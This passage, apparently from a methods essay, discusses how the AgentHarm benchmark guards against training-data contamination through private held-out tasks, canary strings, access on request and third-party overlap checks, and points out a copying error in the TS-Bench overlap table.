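Andriushchenko and colleagues keep 30% of AgentHarm private and have never sent it to a public model service. They run models on their own cloud deployment, which doesn't pass the inputs to the models' developers. The public files also include a canary string, a unique piece of text that lets developers filter the benchmark out of their training data, but only if they search for it.

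A model that scores much higher on the public tasks than on the private ones may have trained on the public ones. This comparison can reveal heavy contamination, but it would often miss a mild case because the private set is small. With 132 private and 264 public tasks, a model whose true score is 50% on both sets could show a difference of up to about 10 points by chance (the 95% range) if all the tasks were independent. If the four versions of a behavior always had the same result, the range would be about 21 points.

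AgentHarm's private tasks have the same authors and harm categories as its public ones, so a model could do well on both because its training data resembled AgentHarm. Keeping a random part of a pool private protects it from memorization, but it is still a random split. Developers who want a private test of new risks, tools or generators have to hold out whole groups and keep those private.

#### Access on request and outside checks

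Authors could share sensitive data only with researchers who apply for access. This suits harmful content because the authors can check who is asking, but readers then depend on the authors' willingness to reply for years. A company may also refuse competitors, who are often the most motivated to find a flaw. Access on request is a reasonable way to share full scenarios but a poor substitute for publishing the identifiers.

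In a third-party check, an outside organization receives both datasets under a confidentiality agreement, calculates the overlap on every property, and publishes only the results. This is the best option when a company's training data and another team's test set must both stay private. The UK AI Security Institute, whose researchers helped write AgentHarm, would be a plausible candidate because it already handles such material. The organization would have to compare the identifiers as well as the text, because text similarity alone can't reveal a shared planner or labeler.

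Independent recalculation also catches ordinary mistakes. In the TS-Bench overlap check, the highest similarity between an AgentHarm request and the training requests from Agent Security Bench is listed as 0.714, which is impossible because the 99th percentile is 0.846. The average in the same row is also 0.714, so someone probably copied it into the wrong column. The error doesn't affect the conclusion, because the same row shows that every request stayed below the 0.9 threshold. Readers can notice the error only because Mou and colleagues published detailed figures that many authors leave out.
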